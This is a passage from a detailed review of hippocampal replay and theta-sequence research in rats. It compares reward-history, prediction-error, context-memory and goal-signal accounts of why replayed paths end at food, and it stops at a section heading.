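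If the finding is sound, seeing the food was enough to make replay favour one arm over the other. This is strong evidence against the idea that replay copies past runs, since there were none to copy. It also rules out a T learned only by running, and a preference based on food the rat had already eaten at the site.

The evidence for a target at the end of the arm is much weaker. Runs to the end matched 7.34 per cent of events and runs from it matched 7.40 per cent, whereas a signal that pulled sequences towards the food should have produced more paths to the end than away from it. The researchers had also excluded the last 20 centimetres of each arm from the place fields, because animals groom and eat there, so they could not test for endpoints at the food. They found no bias towards any section of the rest of the arm.

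The cue therefore changed which part of the space appeared in the sequences. The rats' interest in the cued arm may be enough to explain this, since all four spent more time on the cued side of the stem and looked more towards that arm while the rice was there. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues leave open whether the brain was simulating paths related to the goal or the cued arm had simply recruited already linked groups of cells more effectively. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the rat food on both arms, then signalling which one it would be allowed to reach.

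### Replay around moved barriers

A map can also change when a route closes. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) moved the barriers and the goal between sessions. Their arena was 90 centimetres square, with nine wells and slots for 12 barriers. In most sessions they inserted six barriers in one of 924 possible arrangements, new to the rat. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods, so the arena looked and smelled much the same from one session to the next. The rats alternated between Home and Random wells as in the open field, except that a light marked the Random well.

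Replays went around the barriers. The researchers gave each replayed step a high score if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and a low score if it ran into the barrier. They compared each session's average score with the averages the same replays would have received under the other 923 arrangements. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the true arrangement scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the others. The replays adapted early in each session, even though the rats had by then experienced dozens of conflicting arrangements. The replays followed the barriers equally well whichever way the rat was facing.

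Place fields changed much less. Between neighbouring sessions, 58 per cent of cells kept a stable field, and the overall pattern of firing was stable at 87 per cent of locations. Replays decoded with the fields from a neighbouring session followed largely the same paths. Even when the analysis used only the stable cells, activity was slow to pass between places on opposite sides of a barrier. Many of the other cells recovered their old fields when a nearby barrier returned to its earlier position, so they were not changing at random.

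These results fit a map in which the places stay fixed while the links between them change. In the row of five places, a barrier between C and D would set the transition probabilities between them to zero. No replay from C could then reach E, even though the place fields, the reward history and the goal would be unchanged. Widloski and Foster favour this explanation, but acknowledge that other brain areas might store the barrier arrangement and steer the replay.

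Gao (2023), in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, obtained similar flexibility in a simulation. The model learned links between place cells by exploring, and after it explored the maze with some walls removed, its replays ran through the new openings. Avoiding a wall or using a gap therefore requires an up-to-date map but not a goal, and it may not require planning either. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (2024) notes that it is still unclear whether the brain can use this information to plan or whether the information only reflects the animal's recent experience.

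In the barrier task, replays that began while the rat drank at a Random well also ended at Home more often than at other wells, and the rat was more likely to visit Home after such a replay. But Home was again both the next goal and the most rewarded well. The daily change of Home is less informative than it might appear because replays rerouted so quickly. If links can adapt to new barriers early in a session, they may also adapt to repeated runs to a new well.

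Some links were out of date. A few replays passed straight through barriers, and Widloski and Foster could reproduce these in a simulated network by mixing connections learned before a barrier appeared with connections learned afterwards. Old routes can persist in other tasks too. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025), animals that had run along a new detour replayed it during waking rest after it had closed. Unlike the barriers, the detour changed many place fields, so stable fields with flexible links may be only one of the ways the hippocampus stores a change of route.

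## Rules that select rewarded places for replay

Replay could favour reward even if place cells covered a space evenly and the links along every path were equally strong. Some rule would then have to select experiences for reactivation based on what happened during them. Several models include such a rule, and they make different predictions about replay after the reward moves.

A small example shows the differences. A rat starts each run at C in the row of five places, A to E. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume it never turns back, so its only choice is whether to go left or right. The experimenter has sent it to both ends equally often, but only E has food. Later, the food moves to A.

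### Gain and need

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, take their rule from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience which actions lead to reward. The agent stores a value for each action at each place. This is the total reward it expects after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. It corrects a value with an update called a Bellman backup:

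Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here

- Q(s, a) is the value of action a at place s;
- r is the reward that followed the action;
- s′ is the place the action led to, and max picks the best action a′ available there;
- γ is the discount, as before.

When a rat takes a step, it can update the value of that step. Mattar and Daw propose that each location in a replay is an update of the same kind, made from memory, for a step the rat is not taking. The most useful update is the one that would bring the most extra reward, and they show that this amount is a product:

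priority(s, a) = gain(s, a) × need(s)

Gain is the extra reward the agent would collect on each visit to s because the update has changed what it does there:

gain(s, a) = Σ [π_new(b | s) − π_old(b | s)] Q_new(s, b), summed over every action b at s.

Here π(b | s) is the probability of choosing b at s, and "old" and "new" mean before and after the update. Need is the entry for s in the successor representation, which is the discounted number of visits to s that the agent expects to make, starting from its present location. Gain is zero if the update doesn't change the choice probabilities at s, and need is zero if the agent expects no visits to s.

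In the small case, suppose food is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the rat chooses at random when both directions have the same value. At first both values at C are zero. The rat runs right, finds food at E, and learns that the step from D to E is worth 1. Replaying the step from C to D then raises the value of going right to 0.9. The rat will now go right every time and expect 0.9, whereas choosing at random would have earned it 0.45 on average. The gain is the difference, 0.45.

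This update was worth making only because the value at D had just changed. On a longer route with more choices, each update makes the step before it on the route worth updating, so replay starts at the reward and runs in reverse.

Once the values have settled, gains are small everywhere, and need determines the order of updates. For a rat at C that is about to run to E, need is 1 at C, 0.9 at D, 0.81 at E, and zero at A and B. Updates in that order produce a forward replay to the food. Mattar and Daw found that without the need term, their simulated replays no longer followed single extended paths.

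The rule therefore predicts forward replay before a run and reverse replay after reward. Recordings that Diba and Buzsáki published in 2007 fit this prediction well. On a track, 841 of 887 forward events came before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse events came after one.

Of these two kinds, only forward replay explains why a sequence ends at the reward when the rat is elsewhere. Mattar and Daw simulated a field with walls and found that replay concentrated near the reward, even when they counted only forward sequences and varied the starting place. But they measured how often replay visited each location, not where it stopped. Replay visited the last turn before the reward more often than places closer to the reward, because a choice at the turn matters more.

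### What happens when the food moves

The rat now runs to E and finds nothing. Replaying the step from C to D would lower the value of going right to zero, but going left is also worth zero as far as the rat knows, so the gain is zero. If the rat had known of a half portion at A, worth 0.45 from C, the same replay would have made it go left instead, for a gain of 0.45.

If the value of going right has fallen to zero by the time the rat finds the food at A, replaying the step from C to B has a gain of 0.45, and reverse replay starts from A. Need also changes quickly, because Mattar and Daw had their agent update its transition matrix by moving each probability nine tenths of the way towards the latest step. After one run to A, need is at least nine times as high on the left as on the right, and forward replay from C goes to A.

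The same rule can send replay to places the animal wants to avoid. Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017) gave rats shocks at one end of a track. Replays later ran from the rat's position to that end, but the rat did not go there. The gain term can explain this, since an update that stops the rat from walking into a shock is worth making. So even a real and frequent endpoint may not be a place the animal is trying to reach.

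Forgetting can also make the rule select bad actions for replay. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, studied data from people who moved between pictures worth different numbers of points. Replay in their brain activity between trials favoured moves that had turned out badly, and people were less likely to repeat those moves afterwards. Antonov and colleagues fitted a model in which the values of all actions drift towards the average reward as the agent forgets. The agent keeps taking good actions and so relearns their values, but bad actions slowly come to look better than they are, so replaying them has a larger gain.

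The theory requires an agent to know how an update will change its choices before making the update. Mattar and Daw concede that this is unrealistic. They offer the rule as an account of which memories would be most useful to retrieve, and leave open how a brain could find them.

### Selection by surprise

A simpler rule is to replay whatever was most surprising, as measured by reward-prediction error (the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected).

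After many runs with food at E, the rat in the small case expects food at E and nothing at A. Both errors are zero, so the rule does not favour the rewarded end. When the food moves to A, the empty well at E produces an error of −1 and the food at A an error of +1. If only the size of the error counts, replay should favour both ends equally. If only real visits shrink the errors, replay could even favour the old site for longer than the new one, because the rat stops going to E and the error from its last visit there remains.

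Surprise and gain differ most clearly here. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that not every prediction error gives a reason to change a choice.

*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) used a task designed to separate surprise from reward. Six rats looked for sucrose on a maze with three arms, which gave a reward on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of entries. Entering the same arm twice in a row was never rewarded. Once a rat knew the odds, the same reward was more surprising on the worst arm than on the best. After 15 daily sessions the researchers widened the gap between the odds on the best and worst arms, and for the last two sessions they swapped those odds.

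They then fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the rats' choices and added simulated replay between sessions. Neither random replay nor replay weighted towards the arms with the most reward improved the fit. Always replaying the type of choice with the largest recent error did improve it, even with a single replay between sessions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials.

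This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the replay from behaviour. The model also has no places between the arms, so it can favour an arm but cannot specify where along that arm a path should end.

Roscow and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, a structure involved in learning about reward, in three other rats on the same task. They looked for pairs of cells that fired together during the task and again in ripples during the rest that followed. The most strongly reactivated pairs of one hippocampal and one striatal cell had been most active together as the rat approached the reward site, especially on the arm with the best odds. Their joint firing signaled expected reward. Only pairs within the striatum showed the pattern of a prediction error, firing together more after a reward on the middle arm than after one on the best arm.

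The recordings therefore support the model less directly than its fit to behaviour might suggest. In the cell pairs that include a hippocampal cell, reactivation favoured places where the rat expected reward, which is similar to the usual preference for places where it has already been rewarded. Measuring reactivation in pairs of cells also doesn't show a replay's path or endpoint.

If prediction error selects replay, dopamine neurons in the VTA are an obvious source of the signal, since their firing tracks such errors. In *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, VTA cells that respond to reward fired slightly more when awake replay represented reward sites than replay content alone would predict (p = 0.048). But the electrical response in the VTA peaked 84 milliseconds after the ripple began, which better fits a signal that attaches reward to places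 already being replayed than one that chooses those places. The link between VTA activity and ripples was also weaker in sleep.

*Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* tested the VTA's role by silencing its dopamine neurons. When the reward at one end of a track varied unpredictably between 0 and 0.8 millilitres, the ripple rate depended mostly on the current amount. It was also slightly lower when the previous amount had been larger, as expected for a prediction error, but the correlation was only about −0.1. Silencing the VTA did not change this pattern on a familiar track. On new tracks, it removed the usual concentration of reverse replay at the end with more reward. Reward information in familiar places must therefore come from another source, and the paper suggests the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that also releases dopamine in the hippocampus.

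### Stronger memories without values

Under the third rule, an animal learns faster at the moment it receives a reward. This is the only special effect of reward in CMR-replay, the model from *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*. The rule doesn't involve storing values or calculating errors.

The model represents each place as an item and keeps a context, which is a fading mixture of the current item and recent ones. As the animal moves, the model strengthens links in both directions between the current item and the current context. Each visit strengthens these links more if the item is new or rewarding. The reward boost applies to the rewarded place, not to the places on the way there.

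In the model, awake replay starts from an item cued by the animal's surroundings, while replay in sleep starts from a more random item. The item brings back its context, which makes some other items more likely to come next, and the model draws the next item at random according to those probabilities. That item changes the context, and the process repeats without reusing items. Because neighbouring places share much of their context, the sequence tends to trace a path. Replay has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, and it also stops if it reaches an item from outside the task.

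Neither stopping rule refers to reward. In the small case, a replay from C would tend to reach E more often than A because the contexts around E retrieve E more strongly. The replay could stop at E, but it could just as well continue if there were more places to visit.

When the food moves to A, A's links begin to grow faster. But the model has no value for E that could be lowered when the animal finds the well empty, and ordinary visits still strengthen links a little. Replay should therefore go to both ends for some time, and E should lose its lead only as A catches up.

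The model does give less practised memories a chance to be replayed, because the more often the animal repeats a task, the less likely its items are to start a replay. This affects where replay begins more directly than where it ends. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a broadly similar pattern in people. After feedback on a choice, replay favoured paths the participants had visited less in the recent past. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful, which fits the gain-and-need account better.

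The predictions for the small case are as follows.

| Rule | Food at E for many runs | Rat has just found E empty | Rat has just found food at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain × need | E | No new reason to replay either end | A |
| Size of prediction error | No preference | E | A and E, until the surprise fades |
| Stronger encoding | E | E | E and, increasingly, A |

### Experiments that changed the size of the reward

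Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster (2016), in *Reverse replay of hippocampal place cells is uniquely modulated by changing reward*, had five rats run back and forth on a track with liquid chocolate at both ends. According to Sleep Review, they increased the amount of chocolate on some runs in one experiment and decreased it in another. Reverse replay became more frequent where the reward had increased and less frequent where it had decreased. Forward replay changed little in either experiment.

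Mattar and Daw reproduced this pattern in a simulation where the reward at one end was sometimes four times larger or absent. In both the simulation and the rats, part of the contrast came from the unchanged end, where reverse replays became rarer when the reward at the other end increased and more common when it decreased. The frequency of reverse replay therefore seems to depend on the size of a reward relative to the alternative.

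CMR-replay can produce the increase without values. The context at a food well contains traces of the places the rat has just passed, and a larger reward strengthens the association between the well and that context. A replay that starts at the well is therefore more likely to run back along the rat's approach. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with this experiment.

The 2025 dopamine study found the same effect when it raised the reward at one end from 0.1 to 0.4 millilitres. In one group of rats with a working VTA, reverse replays at that end of a familiar track rose from about one every five minutes of stopping to one every 80 seconds. Neither the rate of forward replay nor the rate of replays that began far from the rat changed consistently. *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* (2019) found a related effect in people. During rest, replay of a picture sequence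 that had led to reward switched from forward to reverse order, while replay of a neutral sequence stayed forward.

These results are good evidence that reward affects which replays occur, but they do little to explain why replays end at reward. A reverse replay that begins while the rat is drinking starts at the reward and ends somewhere else. If a larger reward made replays more likely to end there, rats at the end with less reward should have produced more forward replays towards the end with more. Neither track experiment found a consistent increase. However, the tracks were a weak test because a replay that starts at one end can go in only one direction. An open arena with two reward wells of different value would be a better test.

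Michon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Post-learning hippocampal replay selectively reinforces spatial memory for highly rewarded locations* that replay after learning helps rats remember places with large rewards in particular. That would give a reward-based rule a purpose, but it does not identify the rule.

Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, changed the reward over days instead of laps. Eight rats chose between the arms of a T-shaped maze, where sugar water flowed for four seconds on each side. The researchers then cut the flow on one side to two seconds for five days and raised it to eight seconds for the next five. Each rat went a day or two without a clear preference before switching to the improved side.

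In the six rats with recordings, sleep replay had already shifted towards the improved side by the last of these days, when the rats were still undecided. It shifted no further when their choices later moved to that side. Replay during 20-minute periods of waking rest did not shift significantly at any stage.

This comes close to the case of equally familiar paths. On the undecided day the rats chose both sides about equally often, and for the previous week they had favoured the other side. Familiarity alone would therefore not predict the shift in sleep replay. But the larger reward took twice as long to drink as the reward on the other side, so the rats probably spent longer at the larger one. That would have allowed more awake replays, and the number of awake replays was the best predictor of sleep replay in the lap experiment by Huelin Gorriz and colleagues.

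All three rules can account for the result, because the improved side was more valuable, more surprising and, in CMR-replay, better encoded. The bias lasted beyond the first day of clear preference, which is slight evidence against surprise alone, but one more day may be too short for the surprise to fade. Tong and colleagues also classified replays by side of the maze, so their results do not show whether more replayed paths ended at the water.

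### Does the need term contain a goal?

Need is highest along the route the rat is about to take, which is usually the route to its goal. The rule may therefore seem to assume the replay to the goal that it is meant to explain. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* interprets the rule in much this way, listing a constant preference for the present goal among its predictions and counting replay of other places as evidence against the rule.

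Whether this amounts to goal coding depends on whether a change in the current goal could move the endpoints by itself. In Mattar and Daw's simulations, the agent's state is its location and, on the track, its direction of travel. Its values come from past rewards, and its need term comes from a transition matrix learned on past runs. The same starting place (s), map (M) and reward history (H) therefore give the same priorities, because there is no separate current goal (G) to alter them. As simulated, the rule is biased sampling, though from a map that adapts very fast.

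Need counts the visits expected under the agent's current policy, or way of choosing actions, so it can change when the policy changes, even before the animal moves. *Exploring replay* (2025) restates the theory in the same terms, measuring the benefit of an update from wherever the agent is now or will start.

In the hypothetical experiment, a tone signals A and a buzzer signals B. If the agent's situation is only its location, neither sound affects need, and replay should end at A equally often after both. If its situation includes the sound, the agent has separate values for waiting after the tone and waiting after the buzzer. It expects to go to A after the tone and to B after the buzzer, so need is high along different routes and the replays differ. This is goal coding under the definition used so far, even though no term in the equation is called a goal.

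The current best choice affects the simulations in another way, because a forward replay can be extended into a longer update only by following the highest-valued action at each step. Even if need were equal on both sides of C, such a sequence would continue towards the end the agent valued more.

Rats in the open-field task would need the richer description, because the right destination from a given well depends on whether HOME or a RANDOM well comes next. Mattar and Daw acknowledge that their model would have to be extended for another task in which the animal's location alone does not determine the right choice. With that extension, need at HOME would fall when the rat was about to search elsewhere. This would match Pfeiffer and Foster's finding that HOME was less prominent in replay before those trips. The finding therefore does not distinguish gain × need from a dedicated goal signal,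 but either would require the rat's brain to track which half of the task it was in.

The other two rules make different predictions about the tone and buzzer. CMR-replay starts from whatever the surroundings bring to mind, so if the sound is part of the context, the sound could call up the path to A or to B. A rule based only on surprise would have no surprise to select by once the rat had learned what both sounds meant, because food would always appear where the rat expected it. If replay in a well-trained rat switched with the sound, that would be evidence against surprise as the only rule, but it would not show whether a forecast, a memory or a separate goal signal caused the switch.

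## A current goal as an input to sequence generation

A separate goal signal would have to act on the cells that produce a sequence. Modellers often represent those cells as an attractor network. Cells with neighbouring place fields excite one another while inhibition limits total firing, so activity gathers into a single bump that represents one location at a time. Adaptation in the active cells keeps the bump moving, but it has no preferred direction if the connections are equally strong in every direction.

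An outside input can give the bump of activity a direction. If extra excitation reaches the cells on one side of the bump, those cells start to fire, inhibition quietens the cells on the other side, and the bump moves towards the excited side. An input that always excited the side nearest the goal would pull sequences towards the goal. Since the connections would not have to change, sequences could turn towards a new goal as soon as the input shifted to it.

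### A direction signal in a model of theta sequences

Yu and colleagues built a model of this kind for theta sequences. It has a ring of direction cells, each representing a compass direction, and a flat sheet of place cells. They propose that in the brain, grid cells carry the signal from the ring to the sheet, but the simulation replaces the grid cells with a formula.

The state of each direction cell follows the equation

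τ dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ J_ij f(h_j) − a_i + S_i + G_i

Here

- h_i is the total drive to cell i, and f(h_i) is its firing after inhibition from the whole ring;
- τ sets how quickly the drive changes, and −h_i makes it fade when nothing sustains it;
- J_ij is the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i, which is greatest for cells with similar directions;
- a_i is adaptation, which builds up slowly as the cell fires;
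- S_i is an input that is strongest for cells matching the rat's own heading, and rises and falls with the theta rhythm;
- G_i is the goal input, which is strongest for cells matching the direction from the rat to the goal.

The two inputs compete to set the position of the bump on the ring. If the goal input is strong enough, the bump settles near the goal direction. The active direction cells then excite place cells whose fields lie a set distance from the rat in that direction. This excitation also rises and falls with theta, so the bump on the place-cell sheet moves out towards the goal in each cycle.

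When Yu and colleagues removed the goal input, the simulated sequences pointed alternately to the left and right of the rat's direction of movement. Real theta sequences do much the same when a rat has no particular target. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found this alternation in 16 rats foraging for scattered food. Signals from direction cells seem to steer the alternation. *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks* (2026) reports that inactivating the circuit in one hemisphere biased the sequences towards the opposite side.

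The simulated sequences therefore change with the goal while the connections between cells stay the same, which meets the definition of goal coding. However, the goal input specifies only a direction, so it could point a sequence toward a food well but not make it stop there. The simulations also cover theta sequences, not replay.

The model takes the direction of the goal as given. Yu and colleagues suggest it might come from the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important places, or from the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) propose that it comes from a group of CA1 cells that represent the goal's direction relative to the rat's body. Yu and colleagues found such tuning in about 23 per cent of their cells, but these cells fired no more during sequences towards the goal than during others.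 Many of their simulated place cells also developed similar tuning, even though the place-cell sheet had no built-in goal-direction cells. In their model, the tuning can therefore be a by-product of goal-directed sequences instead of their cause.

### A maze that separates the goal from the direction of travel

To test the model, Yu and colleagues analysed recordings that Ormond and O'Keefe had made in the Honeycomb maze, an array about two metres across made of 61 hexagonal platforms. The rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds, often turning around. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, at least one closer to the goal, and the rat steps onto one. This repeats until the rat reaches the goal. The rat can rarely walk straight to the food, so the direction it faces, the direction it moves and the direction of the goal often differ.

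The recordings came from five rats, with 95 to 117 place cells in each, and contained 137,651 theta sequences. To compare the three directions, Yu and colleagues measured the angle θ between each sequence and a reference direction, then calculated how tightly the angles clustered:

R = √[(Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²] / N

where N is the number of sequences. R is 0 if the angles are spread evenly around the circle and 1 if they are all the same. It was higher for the goal than for movement (p = 0.0016), and higher for movement than for head direction (p = 0.012). The link to the goal remained after the researchers statistically removed the effect of movement. The direction of a sequence also did not predict where the rat would move or turn its head next.

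Crowding does not explain this result, because the place cells' summed firing was no higher at the goal than elsewhere. The sequences also pointed towards the goal more consistently before correct choices of platform than before incorrect ones, even after Yu and colleagues allowed for distance from the goal. The signal is therefore relevant to behaviour, but this does not show that the sequences caused the better choices.

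As a rat crosses a place field, the cell usually fires earlier in each successive theta cycle. The model also predicted that this shift would reverse when the rat moved away from the goal while its sequences still ran towards it. The shift did reverse, but the correlations between firing time and distance travelled were tiny, at −0.026 for movement towards the goal and 0.007 for movement away from it.

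### When the goal moved

The maze separates the goal from the direction of travel, but it does not by itself separate the goal from reward history, because food was always on the same platform within each of these sessions. The bias towards the goal grew over the session, although the rats' performance did not improve. This growth could reflect a goal signal that strengthened with practice or an effect of repeated reward.

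In a further experiment, the researchers moved the goal. After 13 trials with the original goal, they alternated easy trials that led the rat to a new goal with trials that led it back to the old one, where it found no food. Four rats learned to go to the new goal, one of them only after six days of training. Their theta sequences then pointed more consistently towards the new goal than the old one (p = 0.022 in a one-sided test).

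The old goal had a longer history of reward, so a preference based equally on all past rewards would have favoured it. But the rats had found reward more recently at the new goal, and had repeatedly found the old one empty. The result therefore supports either a current-goal signal or a preference based on recent reward.

Yu and colleagues excluded the fifth rat from this analysis. Like the others, it had gone through trials meant to teach it the new location, but it kept going to the old goal. It could have provided a useful comparison. If its theta sequences had still pointed to the old goal, that would have suggested that they followed the rat's own target rather than the most recent reward, though one animal would have been only weak evidence.

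### Replay in the same maze

Yu and colleagues also decoded 537 candidate replay events from moments when the rats were still and at least 50 centimetres from the goal. For each event, they measured the direction from the average decoded location in the first half to the average decoded location in the second half. These directions clustered around the goal direction (p < 0.0001) but showed no relation to head direction (p = 0.50).

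The rats had not moved towards the goal more than in other directions, so the replays were not simply copies of their recent steps. The second half of a replay also tended to lie closer to the goal than the first. But a replay can point towards a goal and stop well short of it or run past it, so the analysis supports a bias in direction without showing how many replays ended at the goal.

Yu and colleagues report what happened to theta sequences after the goal switch, but they describe no such test for replay. The 537 events therefore cannot show whether replay followed the current goal, past reward or a map that had adapted to the task. The theta result cannot answer this question for replay, because theta sequences and replay can differ even within the same task. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that when animals paused during a working-memory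 task, theta sequences favoured the next choice, whereas the rarer ripple events favoured frequently visited places.

To explain replay, Yu and colleagues suggest that theta sequences strengthen the links between place cells along the way to the goal, and that replay later follows those links. This explanation does not require a goal signal at the moment of replay. It fits Tang and colleagues' finding that ripples preferentially replayed goal-directed theta sequences. In the notation used earlier, the goal (G) would first shape the map (M), and replay would then be a biased sample from that map.

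This could also solve a problem with the worn-path account, which is that a rat's return trips cancel the bias from its trips to food. Suppose a rat shuttles between A and E in the row of five places, with food only at E. Suppose also that three quarters of its theta sequences at every place run towards E, whichever way the rat is moving. If links follow the theta sequences, each replayed step goes towards E with probability 0.75. A three-step replay from C will then end at E 42 per cent of the time and at A less than 2 per cent, even though the rat runs equally often in each direction.

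If the food moved to A, theta sequences could switch toward A at once, while replay would keep going to E until the links changed. The links might change within seconds. Even at the slower of the two learning rates considered earlier, about 70 theta sequences at a place would remove the old preference there, and a rat produces that many in six to twelve seconds of movement. To detect a goal signal acting directly on replay, experimenters would have to change the goal and examine replay before new theta sequences reshaped the map.

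### Opposite results from the same open-field recordings

Studies also disagree about whether theta sequences in the open field favour the goal. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that theta sequences extended further ahead when rats were travelling to more distant goals, and that they predicted the rats' destination. But in 2022 Pfeiffer found that sequences in the open-field recordings followed the rat's movement more closely than the direction of HOME. Yu and colleagues analysed the same eight sessions and found the reverse for returns to HOME (p = 0.003). They cite Pfeiffer's paper for its decoding method but do not discuss the contradiction.

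The two analyses used very different samples and measures.

| | Pfeiffer | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rat's location | Within 25 cm of HOME | Anywhere in the arena |
| Rat's speed | Above 10 cm/s | Above 5 cm/s |
| Direction of movement | 30° to 180° away from HOME | Any |
| Sample | 1,162 theta cycles from trials 8 to 11 | 85,210 theta sequences from whole sessions, split into returns and searches |
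| Part of the cycle | A fixed half | The longest stretch running outwards, at least half a cycle |
| Measure | How fast the decoded location advances in each direction | How tightly sequence directions cluster around each direction |
| Stronger influence | Movement | Goal, during returns to HOME |

Pfeiffer looked only near HOME because the sequences were short, about 8 centimetres on average. He also excluded moments when the rat was heading almost straight for HOME, since the directions of movement and goal would then be nearly the same. This exclusion makes the comparison cleaner, but it also selects moments when the rat may not have been trying to reach HOME.

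Pfeiffer's stated criteria do not exclude searches for RANDOM wells, and the size of the sample, 1,162 theta cycles, suggests that it included them. The rats produced 2,953 cycles during returns to HOME in those trials. If the whole sample had come from returns, nearly 40 per cent of those cycles would have occurred within 25 centimetres of HOME while the rat was heading elsewhere. That seems far too many for rats that had learned to run directly to HOME. If the sample did include searches, HOME was not the current goal for part of it.

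The measures could also give opposite results for the same sequences. For example, a rat might move at right angles to the direction of HOME, with HOME on its left half the time and on its right the other half. Of every ten sequences, six might run 5 centimetres towards HOME and four might run 12 centimetres straight ahead. On average, the decoded location would advance 3 centimetres towards HOME and 4.8 centimetres in the direction of movement, so movement would score higher on a measure like Pfeiffer's. But R would be 0.6 for the goal and 0.4 for movement, because it counts each sequence equally regardless of length.

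Yu and colleagues' approach has weaknesses too. They included moments when the rat was running almost straight to HOME, when its direction of movement is hard to separate from the goal direction. If a rat curves towards HOME and its theta sequences point where it is about to go, the sequences will point closer to the goal direction than to its current direction of movement. They ruled out this kind of anticipation in the Honeycomb maze, but the same check is needed in the open field, where rats can run in curves.

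The goal bias in the open field was also small. In another analysis, Yu and colleagues scored each sequence by the cosine of its angle to the goal direction. The score is 1 if the sequence points straight at HOME and averages 0 if directions are random. Their fitted coefficients imply an average of about 0.07 during searches and 0.16 during returns. The implied averages for the direction of movement were about 0.07 during searches and 0.05 during returns.

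The movement scores are surprisingly low. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the direction signal normally swings about 30 degrees to either side of the rat's heading. Sequences that swung this far from the direction of movement would score about 0.87. Either many of the decoded directions must have been noisy, or the method must often have picked out something other than a clean sequence. But random noise would weaken the relationships with both the goal and movement, and would not by itself make the goal look more important.

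The open-field recordings provide moderate evidence that theta sequences lean towards HOME when the rat is returning there. Pfeiffer's result limits how general that lean can be but does not rule it out. Researchers could test the disagreement by applying both measures to the same theta cycles, using only cycles from returns on which the rat was not yet heading for HOME.

### A moving target

A task with no fixed goal provides better evidence for a fast-changing input. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (*Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, 2026) studied rats that chased food on a string. The researchers used a fishing rod to move the food quickly and unpredictably around the arena (*The Brain's Searchlight*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). The usual left-right pattern of theta sequences in the entorhinal cortex narrowed, and the sequences pointed towards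 the food. Mesa reports that when a rat lost track of the food, the sequences turned towards the food before the rat did.

The food kept moving to new places, so a map biased by past reward could not easily have followed it. An input must have steered the sequences from moment to moment. Edvard Moser, one of the researchers, favours the broader interpretation that this input represents whatever has the rat's attention, which need not be a goal. In the Honeycomb maze, the rat had to remember an unmarked platform, so the steering does not depend on seeing the target. Neither finding shows that the same input operates during replay, when the theta rhythm is usually absent.

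### A network that imagines paths

A goal can also affect a sequence without an input that pulls the sequence towards a target. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained an artificial network to navigate mazes and let it simulate paths before moving. Each maze was a four-by-four grid with walls and one hidden reward. Once the network found the reward, the program moved the network to a random square, and it had to return to the reward as many times as it could within 20 seconds of simulated time.

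The network had 100 units connected to one another, so their activity could carry information from one moment to the next. Jensen and colleagues trained it on 8 million episodes with varying walls and reward locations, then froze the connections. After that, the network could adapt to a new maze only through changes in its activity.

At each point the network could take a step, which cost 400 milliseconds, or simulate a path, which cost 120. A simulated path worked as follows:

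1. The network used its current activity to estimate the most likely reward location, which became the imagined goal for the whole path.
2. It drew a step at random from its policy, using the probabilities it currently assigned to each move.
3. It predicted where that step would lead and updated a temporary copy of its activity as if it had gone there.
4. It repeated the second and third steps until it reached the imagined goal or had taken eight steps.
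5. It returned to its actual location and received the simulated steps as an input, along with whether they had reached the goal.

Simulating a path that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that path's first step, and simulating one that failed made it less likely to do so. When Jensen and colleagues made the network simulate more paths before it set off, it needed fewer steps to reach the reward.

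The goal is present in two forms. The network's activity holds a memory of where the reward is, which influences the direction of a simulated path because the policy depends on that activity. The imagined goal is a separate variable read from the activity, and it determines where the path stops and whether it counts as successful. If a programmer changed only the imagined goal, simulated paths would still tend to head for the remembered location, but they would stop if they reached the new one.

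The paths are therefore samples from a policy that depends on the goal. In Yu and colleagues' model, the goal input acts as an extra force that draws paths to a target, but this network has no such force. This still counts as goal coding, because a change in the remembered goal can change the paths while the connections stay fixed. But in every episode, the goal is the only place where the network has found reward. Its activity could represent either where it must go or where it was rewarded, and the task does not require it to distinguish the two.

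The stopping rule alone can also make more sequences end at the goal. In the row of five places, a three-step walk from C with even odds of going left or right ends at E 12.5 per cent of the time. If the walk must stop as soon as it reaches E, it ends there 25 per cent of the time, although no step has become more likely to go towards E. A goal could therefore produce a termination bias in replay by stopping sequences, by steering them, or both.

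### Comparing the network with rats

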